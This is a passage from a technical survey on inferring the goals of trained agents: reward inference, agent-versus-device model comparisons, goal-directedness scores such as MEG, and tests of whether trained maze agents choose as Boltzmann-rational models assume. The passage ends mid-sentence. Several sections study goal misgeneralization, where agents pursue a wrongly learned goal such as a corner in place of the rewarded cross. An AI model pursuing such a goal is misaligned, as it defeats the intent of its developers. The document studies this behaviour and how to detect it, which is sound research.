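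They tested 12 kinds of agent in random 14×14 mazes with seven rewarded squares. Six kinds were an optimal agent and five biased ones, and the other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. Each score is the true return from planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Observed agent | Exact planner, no bias assumed | Network trained on optimal agents | Network trained on Boltzmann agents | Network trained on the observed kind |
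|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Hyperbolic, with noise | 47.7 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

Learning the bias gave the best average score. But for agents without noise, the exact planner did better even when it ignored their bias, because the network was only an approximate planner. Unmodelled noise lowered the score far more than unmodelled bias did. Shah and colleagues suggest that identifying the best square is enough for a nearly perfect score, so the score may understate the harm from bias.

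The results in the last column require 7,000 examples of the agent's behaviour with known rewards. Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This worked when they first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, with an average of 86.4%. Without that step, the average was 2.6%.

Yet the failed version predicted behaviour better. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started from optimal agents. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, so accurate prediction in new mazes is not enough to validate an inferred goal.

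In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a network on many tasks with known rewards to map behaviour directly to reward. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses those numbers to predict the reward in any given state. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction.

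The posterior mean of the reward minimises the expected squared error, so the network's output approaches it with unlimited data. Schwarzer and colleagues prove this for a sufficiently flexible network, trained to the best possible fit on rewards sampled from the whole state space. The result also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Planning for the mean reward gives the highest expected return, but the mean doesn't show how uncertain the inference is. For example, if the behaviour leaves two exits equally likely to hold the reward, the network predicts half the reward at each.

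On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the method came close to the maximum for all 12 kinds of agent. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task. In one test, the arm gestured towards where an object should go but did not pick it up. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 for how close they brought the object to its goal, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no progress. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

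The method needs a lot of labelled data for hard tasks. In another pick-and-place test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The score was 0.78 with the full dataset but 0.02 with 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states missed places a policy might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, and new policies went to those instead of the goal.

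### What a dataset of trained agents would teach

Few examples of human behavior come with known rewards, but trained agents can supply many because their training rewards are on record. The software package in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) already includes trained agents with their goals, and each single-goal agent was trained for 300,000 steps.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network on 120 such agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Each agent preferred one of four objects in a grid world. Some could not see the maze, some saw a small window of it but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The observer learned only to predict behaviour, but its internal representation of a new agent separated these three types, and separated the sighted agents by preferred object. It also showed that some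 agents without memory followed walls on the left and others on the right, which the researchers had not known. With a dataset like this, researchers could therefore model the errors that trained networks make instead of assuming a rationality model.

The observer learns patterns specific to the agents in its training set. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, an observer trained on nearly deterministic agents was worse at predicting more random ones, and vice versa. An observer trained on agents from one learning algorithm may learn little about agents from another.

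The labels are a more serious problem, because they record the training reward and not the learned goal. The blind agents' behaviour did not reveal which object they preferred, and the observer's description of that preference stayed at its default. That is harmless because it shows uncertainty, but a consistently wrong label is worse. Suppose 100 agents in a dataset walk to the empty top right corner after the cross has moved. Ninety were trained to reach the cross, in mazes where it was always in that corner, and ten were trained to reach the corner itself. Supervised Reward Inference would learn to infer "cross" from this behaviour with probability 0.9. That probability is correct for the training reward but not for the goal the agents pursue, and more examples of the same kind would only reinforce it.

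Training the agents in mazes where the cross and the corner are far apart would make the labels more reliable, because an agent would have to pursue the rewarded one to earn its reward. If the dataset included agents trained this way on each goal, an agent that had wrongly learned to seek the corner would resemble the corner-trained examples, even if it had been trained to reach the cross. This works only for wrong goals that are included in the dataset. It also assumes that an agent that learned to seek the corner by accident behaves like one that was trained to reach it.

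## Grid-world tests of whether a system is better described by a goal or by a rule

To detect a system that only follows a few reflexes, an investigator needs a competing hypothesis that contains no goal. Orseau and colleagues provide one by distinguishing agents, which have goals, from devices, which only follow rules. Their method uses a system's moves to compute the probability that it is an agent and the probability that it is a device.

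The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but attributing to it the goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as "if the room is too cold, start heating".

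### Two ways to predict the same moves

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the system can move up, down, left or right.

Under the agent hypothesis, the system is epsilon-greedy and is heading for one of the four balloons, each equally likely beforehand. To find the likelihood for each balloon, Orseau and colleagues take the epsilon-greedy model's average over all values of ε, then multiply it by 1/k for every best move and by 1/(4 − k) for every other move, where k is the number of moves tied for best at that step. They average the four likelihoods to get the likelihood of the agent hypothesis.

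Averaging over ε in effect updates the estimate of the system's reliability after each move. The first move has probability 1/2 of being a best one. After one best move, the probability that the next is also a best one rises to 2/3, and after two it rises to 3/4. Twenty best moves in a row, with no ties, therefore have a probability of 1/21.

Under the device hypothesis, the system reacts to its last move and to the cell ahead of it, in the direction of that move. The cell can be a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons, which makes 24 possible situations. A fixed rule assigns one move to each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such rules. Devices can also deviate from their rule at random. Averaging over all these possibilities gives

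P(moves | device) = product over situations of 3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!,

where n is the number of times the situation came up and n₁ to n₄ count the moves made in it. This formula also learns from each move. It gives the first move in a new situation a probability of 1/4. If the same situation comes up again, it gives the same move a probability of 2/5, and then 3/6.

The huge number of rules does not automatically favor the device hypothesis, because its probability is spread over all of them and the right move has to be learned separately in each situation. Under the agent hypothesis, a single goal predicts the right moves in every situation, provided that the goal is among the candidates.

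The two hypotheses have equal priors, so the posterior probability of each is its likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods.

### Six hand-made trajectories

Orseau and colleagues themselves chose the system's moves, then computed the *negative log likelihood* of each trajectory under both hypotheses. This is minus the natural logarithm of the trajectory's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. Each unit of difference between the two numbers multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the lower number by about 2.7.

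| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 moves | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 moves to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target partway, one fixed goal assumed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes its target partway, switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 |
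| Moves at random for 100 moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A system that circles a two-by-two block in open space illustrates the first row. In 25 moves it encounters one situation seven times and three others six times each, and it always makes the same move in a given situation. The device formula gives a probability of 1/120 for the first situation and 1/84 for each of the others. The product of all four corresponds to a score of 18.1, close to the reported one. The agent hypothesis does worse than random guessing, which would score 34.7, because about half the moves in a circle lead away from any balloon.

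The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by odds of about 940 to 1. The route to the blue balloon was nearly twice as long as necessary, yet it favours the agent hypothesis by about 100,000 to 1. This is because the longer trajectory contains more evidence, and the blue balloon was hard enough to reach that the simple rules predicted the route poorly.

For the random walk, both hypotheses do worse than guessing every move at random, which scores 138.6. The device hypothesis does slightly better of the two, so its posterior probability is 0.92. The method only compares these two hypotheses, so a high probability for one does not mean that it predicts the system well.

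The change of target shows how much the result depends on the rationality model. The system heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one before reaching the first. If the agent hypothesis allows only one goal per trajectory, the device hypothesis is favoured by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then used a *switching prior*, which allows the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). With this prior, the same moves favour the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one.

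If the goal never changes, the switching prior worsens the score by at most ln(t + 1), which is only 4.6 after 100 moves. The prior does not combine well with the exact average over ε, so Orseau and colleagues averaged over 50 evenly spaced values of ε instead.

### Goal misgeneralization as a model comparison

Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define goal misgeneralization formally. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in a test environment unlike those in training,

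1. it obtains little of the training reward, and
2. the agent hypothesis gives its trajectories a higher probability, on average, than the device hypothesis does.

The second condition excludes agents that have merely lost a capability. If a trajectory meets this condition, the investigator can then compute a posterior over the possible goals.

The definition does not specify a rationality model. Langosco and colleagues suggest either the maximum-entropy model or one built by training networks on each candidate reward and recording how they behave. The second would include the errors that training actually produces, but they consider it intractable.

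To check the definition, they used a 20×20 grid and the epsilon-greedy model, without the switching prior. The possible goals were every accessible square and the marked goal itself, wherever it was. The devices saw only the type of cell ahead of them, which could be empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The check used four types of trajectory, each from a random starting position:

| Type | Moves | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
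|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, unless it happens on a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison classified all four as intended, but these were scripted shortest paths and random walks, not the behaviour of trained networks. Langosco and colleagues designed the second type to resemble what their trained maze agents did but did not run the comparison on those agents.

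The capability failure is also a weak test of the device hypothesis. Its random phase lasted up to 50 moves, and guessing 50 moves at random scores 69.3, about the same as the device score of 69. The test distinguished purposeful from aimless movement, but none of the four policies was a competent rule-follower, such as a system that follows walls.

Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They add that some systems, such as groups of interacting agents, do not fit naturally into either category.

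### How the comparison treats a memorised table

Suppose a policy has memorised one move for every cell of the grid, and those moves always lead to the top right corner. It is a device in the ordinary sense, because it maps inputs to outputs without planning or representing a corner. But it follows the same trajectories as a planner that seeks the corner, and the comparison would classify it as an agent with a probability close to 1. The device hypothesis does not include this policy, because the devices in both studies cannot see their position.

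Adding tables of this kind to the device hypothesis would not change the result at first. Suppose the policy takes a 20-move route, and two moves tie for best at ten steps. Every cell is new, and the device formula gives each move a probability of 1/4, so the device hypothesis scores 27.7. With four possible goals, the agent hypothesis scores 11.4.

If the policy repeats exactly the same route, the evidence gradually shifts toward the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis assigns equal probability to both options at every tie, so it loses ln 2 each time the policy breaks one, while the device formula's predictions adjust to the policy's usual choice. On the 21st identical run, the device hypothesis overtakes the agent hypothesis, with a score of 152.3 against 153.0. A planner that always broke ties the same way would be reclassified on the same run, so the result depends on an assumption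 about ties and does not show whether the system plans.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a much larger class of devices, made up of all computer programs. A program of length ℓ bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ). A table with one of four moves for each of 400 cells takes 800 bits, whereas naming one cell as a goal takes about 9. But a program that contains a planner and a goal is also a device. The device hypothesis can therefore match any agent by adding the fixed number of bits needed to describe the planner, and further observation can't push the odds for the agent past the limit set by that number.

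Penalising devices for computing time as well as length can weaken this effect. But this creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time it spends planning, so any system that can be described as an agent may look like one. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. The result then depends on how the investigator sets these penalties, which fits the paper's description of agency as relative to an observer.

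Using a larger set of goals also has limits. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that a policy is deterministic if and only if some combination of a goal and an environment makes it the single best policy. This holds even for a table filled in at random. They therefore question whether testing if a system's behaviour is optimal for something can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

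The theorem allows any goal and any environment, including an imaginary one. When the goals are limited to four balloons in a known maze, a table filled in at random would usually fit none of them. The comparison works because the list is short, but a short list can leave out a system's real goal. A wall-follower scores as a device partly because "stay away from walls" was not one of the four goals.

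Changing the environment can show whether an agent follows a memorised table of moves for each position or a more general policy that uses the layout, because the table fails when the walls move. Arghal and colleagues tested their language model by reflecting, rotating and transposing its grids, and by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to its performance, so it was not using such a table. The test does not show that the model plans, since a rule such as "move towards the goal and go round obstacles" would also work on a rotated grid.

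### Scoring a policy against random choice

The choice of device class matters so much that later researchers tried to do without one. MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal only with random behaviour. The resulting score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|)) ].

Here π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for a given utility function, |A| is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The expectation is taken over the agent's own behaviour. The calculation finds the reliability β at which the utility function best predicts the agent, then measures how much better it predicts the agent than a random guess does.

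In a simple example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one decision between two options.

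Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. Since β can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. The score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's choices, but not whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between an agent and its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than random.

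When the utility function is unknown, MEG searches for the one with the highest score. The investigator must choose what the utility can depend on. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to take the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using utilities that depend on states. A memorised table that leads to a corner still scores as highly as a planner with the same policy, because MEG depends only on the policy.

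They tested the measure in a 4×10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in the top right corner. Wind sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. The policies were computed, not learned by a network. In one test, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy each time:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
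|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first row shows that the search over utilities is imperfect, because a complete search would have scored at least as well as the true reward. The search used a neural network to represent the utility and could stop at a good solution without finding the best one.

In the other rows, a wrong reward predicts the agent's behavior better than the true one. The optimal policy consistently goes to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares makes a sharper prediction. This is an error if the investigator is trying to recover a known objective, but the narrower goal better describes the agent in this grid. The two goals would make different predictions only if something made the nearest squares unattractive or unreachable.

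A second test added random moves to the policy. With ε = 0.1, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility found scored 26.1. The rationality model is a likely reason for the drop. Random moves are as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, and to allow for serious errors there, β has to be so low that the model predicts nearly random behaviour everywhere. An agent that pursues the true reward 90% of the time can therefore look almost aimless under this model.

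MEG also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal in the variables measured, so a low score does not show that the agent has no goal.

A low score can also result from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by first estimating what an agent is capable of, then comparing its performance with the performance those abilities would allow:

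goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return).

If random choice earns 10 and an agent could earn 60 but earns 35, its score is 0.5. A score above 1 would mean the investigator had underestimated the agent's abilities. This measure requires a task with a known return, so it can show how fully an agent pursues an assigned goal but not which other goal it might have.

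### Comparing a policy with randomly generated ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the device class with random policies. One way to generate a policy is to pick a random action for every state. Another is to assign random rewards and compute a policy that is optimal for them. Their score is

G = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | random actions).

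A policy that is optimal for many reward functions gets a high score. Using *sparse* rewards, where only a few transitions have any reward, favours policies with simple goals and limits the influence of convoluted rewards, which can make any policy optimal.

Listing all reward functions is impossible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier estimates a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' theorem gives G = p / (1 − p).

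The first test used 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier learned that reward-based policies stay in the same state less often and pass through states with more exits. But it could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread over all transitions. In environments with unstructured random transitions, 10,000 reward functions led to almost as many different optimal policies, which makes optimal policies hard to distinguish from random ones.

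Xu and Rivera then used trained agents in Taxi, a small simulation in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 agents on random sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and a classifier learned to tell the two groups apart. Each agent was a table with one action for each of 500 states, filled in by reinforcement learning, so the same policy can be both a memorised table and the result of training on a reward.

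The classifier did poorly on policies from outside these groups. It rated agents trained on Taxi's own reward as if they had been trained on dense rewards, although that reward is fairly sparse. In another check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the cab got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the scores, but the classifier failed this test. They call these results inconclusive. The classifier may have learned differences between its two training sets that have little to do with goals.

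They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a loss computed on either one random token or every token of each text, as a rough analogue of sparse and dense rewards. A classifier that distinguished the two kinds of model by their internal activations transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another, and it placed models trained on ten tokens between the two. The method of fine-tuning therefore leaves a detectable trace, but interpreting that trace as a sign of more or less goal-directed behaviour requires accepting the analogy with rewards.

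### The objection that the score depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure how well a system fits the formal model someone chose to apply, not an objective property of the system.

One of the examples Rajcic and Søgaard use to examine MEG is a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. MEG is zero, and they point out that this is also the highest score any mouse could get there. This is a problem if MEG is meant to show whether the mouse wants cheese, but less of one if it measures evidence, since a maze without cheese provides none.

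Their argument about how specific goals are is harder to answer. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or any food, and it may want it now or later. Further experiments can distinguish any two of these goals by offering the mouse a choice between them. But one can always add another condition to a goal, so no finite set of experiments rules out every version.

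Adding a second mouse creates a different difficulty, because each mouse's best move then depends on the other's reasoning. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Solving such problems exactly takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This would be a problem for agents that work with people or with each other, though it matters little for a single agent in a simulated maze.

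*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. Any system with inputs and outputs can be explained as pursuing some goal, so deciding whether it meaningfully pursues one requires a further principle, such as how useful the explanation is. The choice of that principle makes the answer relative to an observer.

Orseau and colleagues could accept much of this, since they present their probability as subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful when researchers state their assumptions and limit the methods to suitable settings. The practical disagreement is therefore about how far a score from one model can be trusted under another. Changing the model can have a large effect, since the switching prior reversed odds of a trillion to one.

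A good approximation may be enough for some purposes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reasons about an agent's incentives without assuming human-like values, and requires only that the agent's behaviour be close to maximising some objective. The approximation must still hold in the situations where this reasoning is applied, and a good fit in one maze does not show that it holds in others.

Examining a system's internals could reduce the reliance on behavioural assumptions, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that it will reveal goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, although they accept that the choice of classifier may explain the result. Sorting points into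 two groups is also a poor proxy for pursuing a goal over many steps.

Arghal and colleagues cite this critique and respond by combining behavioural tests with an analysis of the language model's activations. They decoded a rough map of the grid from the activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The map makes it possible to distinguish a move that is wrong for the real maze from one that is wrong even for the maze as the model represents it. The map alone does not reveal the model's goal, because a system with the goal of avoiding the goal square would also need to represent its location.

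## Do trained agents choose as the rationality models assume?

An investigator inferring a person's goals has to guess how that person turns goals into actions. With a trained agent, the investigator can look up the training algorithm, and some algorithms are designed to produce exactly the policy that a standard rationality model describes. However, the trained network may fall short of that policy, possibly in ways that mislead the inference.

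### What each training algorithm aims at

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced *soft Q-learning*, which trains a network to maximise its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof of what this objective leads to. Take a single decision with action values Q(a), and let π\* be the policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Writing out the KL divergence of any policy π from π\* and rearranging gives

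Σ π(a)Q(a) + α × entropy of π = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α) − α × KL divergence of π from π\*.

The left side is the objective. The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the single best policy.

The same argument works in every state of a longer task if Q includes future entropy bonuses. The first term on the right is then the soft value V(s), and the result is the maximum causal entropy model, with α fixed by the training settings. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that this differs from Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent randomizes its current choice but does not seek states that will allow varied choices later.

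Schulman and colleagues' version replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Developers also use this kind of penalty to fine-tune language models.

Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate action values without an entropy bonus. When the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomness comes from exploration. The agent explores epsilon-greedily, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

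*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) identifies a set of axioms that only the Boltzmann form satisfies, and epsilon-greedy choice breaks one of them. An agent with ε = 0.1 that draws its random moves from all the available actions takes the better of two actions 95% of the time, or 19 times as often as the other. Adding a third, useless action spreads the random moves over three actions instead of two and raises that ratio to 28, although the first two actions are worth the same as before. Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio between the first two actions would not change.

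Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, adjusts action probabilities directly in small steps. It often includes an entropy bonus, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an auxiliary term, not the central objective. The usual bonus covers only the entropy of choices in the states already sampled, so it doesn't reward the agent for moving to states with more options. If PPO converged exactly, with separate probabilities for every state, the algebra above would give π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/c), where c is the weight on the bonus and Q is the ordinary value of an action given the agent's own later behaviour, including its mistakes.

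| Training algorithm | Policy if training succeeds exactly | Closest rationality model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | Exponential of soft values | Maximum causal entropy |
| Deep Q-learning, exploration on | Best action, with occasional random moves | Epsilon-greedy |
| Deep Q-learning, exploration off | Always a best action | Optimal |
| PPO with an entropy bonus | Exponential of the agent's own action values | Similar to Boltzmann-rational |

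### Why the finished network may not match

Training usually stops before reaching an exact solution. Suppose an agent can leave through a door for a reward of 1 or enter a second room for no immediate reward. In that room, it can pull a lever worth 1.6 or one worth nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The agent starts by choosing at random. Each update is a *soft policy improvement*, which computes the soft values of the current policy and then sets the new action probabilities from the exponentials of those values.

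While the agent pulls levers at random, entering the room is worth only 0.78, so after one update it leaves through the door 90% of the time. It also learns from that update to pull the better lever, which raises the value of entering the room to 1.44. After the second update, it enters the room 99% of the time. An investigator who assumed that the policy after one update was final would infer that the agent values the door 0.22 more than the lever route, although the door is worth 0.44 less under the training reward.

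The way an investigator runs the network also affects whether its choices fit the model. An agent trained with α = 0.1 that chooses between levers worth 1 and 0.8 should pull the better one 88% of the time. In *greedy* evaluation, the network always takes its most probable action, so it pulls the better lever every time. Under the maximum-entropy model, 100 such pulls are more than 300,000 times as likely if the levers differ by 1 as they are if the levers differ by 0.2, the true difference. The investigator would still identify the better lever but greatly overestimate how much better it is.

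Function approximation causes a third mismatch. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) extended the maximum-entropy approach by training a policy network alongside the value networks. The paper proved that an idealised version of the method, with finitely many actions, finds the best policy within a chosen family. But the practical version alternates between updating the value networks and the policy network, without running either step to convergence.

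Trained agents often draw their actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the exact maximum-entropy policy uses both sides equally, but a policy with one peak tends to settle on one side. An investigator who assumed the robot followed the exact policy would then infer that it prefers that side.

### Errors that repeat

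The standard likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the agent's actions, which treats each error as an independent random event. This is correct for epsilon-greedy exploration, where the program draws a new random number at every step, but not for errors that come from the network's weights, which recur whenever the agent returns to the same state.

Suppose a network in the corridor with two exits has learned to seek exit A, but a fault makes it always step right in cell 4. An investigator starts it in that cell 20 times, records only the first move of each run, and assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10. One step right lowers the estimated probability that the network seeks A from 0.5 to 0.18. Treating all 20 steps as independent lowers it to about 1 in 23 trillion. But if the network is deterministic, the last 19 runs add no information.

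A likelihood can allow for repetition by giving the agent a separate habit in each state. The investigator still expects an agent that wants A to step left 82% of the time on average over many states, but allows the rate in any one state to be much higher or lower. The table uses a beta distribution for this rate:

| Assumption about errors in the same state | Probability of A after 20 steps right |
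|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00000000000004 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Always repeated | 0.18 |

Testing an agent in new states gives more information than repeating old ones, but the agent can make the same error in many states. A network that is drawn to a particular shape will approach it in every maze, and after enough mazes an investigator could become very confident that reaching the shape is the agent's goal. The agent's moves alone do not show whether it approaches the shape because of a fault in perception or because the shape is part of its learned goal.

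### What maze agents choose between

Brown and Young tested whether trained networks have consistent preferences between objects. They used PPO to train networks with 4.8 million parameters. Every training episode took place in a new maze, which the network received as an image and which contained a goal object in one of three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents, one for each possible object, had a single training stage of 3 million steps. Further training on a second goal produced another 96 agents, and the main analysis of preferences used all 108. The study's other 190 agents trained with a distractor object that had no effect on the reward.

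The 24 test objects, which make 276 pairs, included one new colour and two new shapes. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Agents trained without distractors had never seen two objects in one maze, so their training did not require them to choose consistently between objects.

Brown and Young gave each object an *Elo score*, as in the rating system for chess players. The formula for the probability of choosing A over B is

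P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

This is the Boltzmann formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Averaged over nearly all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

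The result is good evidence that most preferences form a consistent order, but it does not favour the Boltzmann formula over other rules that give each object one score. An agent that chose the higher-scoring object 80% of the time, whatever the difference in scores, would have an equally predictable order.

On held-out pairs, the predicted choice probabilities differed from the observed choice rates by an average of 9 percentage points. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 18 points (a mean squared error of 0.034), so many predictions were close but some were far off.

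Brown and Young also fitted a separate value for every object and agent directly to all three outcomes, with the value of "neither" fixed at zero. Even then, the average KL divergence between observed and predicted outcomes was 0.092. If the Boltzmann formula were exactly right, sampling noise from 100 episodes would produce a divergence of about 0.01. The formula therefore describes these agents only approximately, and more data would not remove the mismatch.

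One possible reason is that some agents get stuck. Suppose an agent reaches an attractive object in 80% of mazes when it ignores the other object. The formula predicts that if the other object were equally attractive, the agent would reach neither in only 11% of mazes. But if the agent gets stuck in a fifth of mazes, whatever objects they contain, it would still reach neither in 20%.

The scores also give little information about single moves. The agents' entropy coefficient was 0.01 and their discount factor was 0.95. When an agent is next to the goal, reaching it is worth 1, while walking into a wall first is worth 0.85. An agent that had converged to the exponential form would walk into the wall about 3 times in 10 million. Such a nearly deterministic agent could still choose crosses over rings in 80% of episodes because the objects' positions vary. For example, it might go to the cross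 unless the ring is much closer. The randomness in the Elo model may therefore represent differences between mazes instead of random choice by the agent, and a β fitted to final choices may be badly wrong for individual moves.

An investigator could test directly whether a network's moves fit the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the log odds between two moves equal β times the difference in their values. Plotting the log odds against the difference in value over many states should give a straight line. If the difference in value is the same in two states, but the network takes the better move 99% of the time in one and 60% in the other, no single β fits both. The method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can find the best β from recorded trajectories. The investigator can then measure the remaining misfit by comparing the average log probability that the fitted model assigns to the recorded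 moves with the average that the network assigns.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) proposes using averages to test whether a language model agent's choices follow a Boltzmann-type distribution. If they do, the agent's mean reward and the entropy of its choices should approach their limits at linked rates. In two tasks, reward rose during training and entropy fell in the later stages. Many other choice rules would produce the same trend, so the test depends on how closely the two curves match the predicted relationship.

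### How earlier training shapes later choices

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape to measure how much each agent valued that feature. The cross was the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the balance depended on the object the agent was trained to reach. An agent trained to reach a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

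An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened its learning of the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red strongly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. An investigator who builds a hypothesis space only from the latest training reward may leave out part of what the agent pursues.

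Brown and Young's *latent policy gradients* model predicts these preferences from the training history. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, and gives an object with features φ the value v = φ · Sw. The matrix S controls how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. If the training goal is the only object, the modelled agent reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)). For each training stage, the model adjusts w by gradient ascent on

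p + τ × entropy of p,

where τ sets how reliably the modelled agent pursues its goal. The final w from one stage is the starting point for the next. With no distractor, the slope of this objective is zero when v = 1/τ, so training moves the goal's value towards that number. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

If all values start at zero, the fitted matrix implies that training on a red cross also gives a black cross a value of 0.99 and a red ring a value of 0.35. The modelled agent would then choose the black cross over the red ring 65% of the time.

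The model has 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared its predictions with those of simpler and more flexible models:

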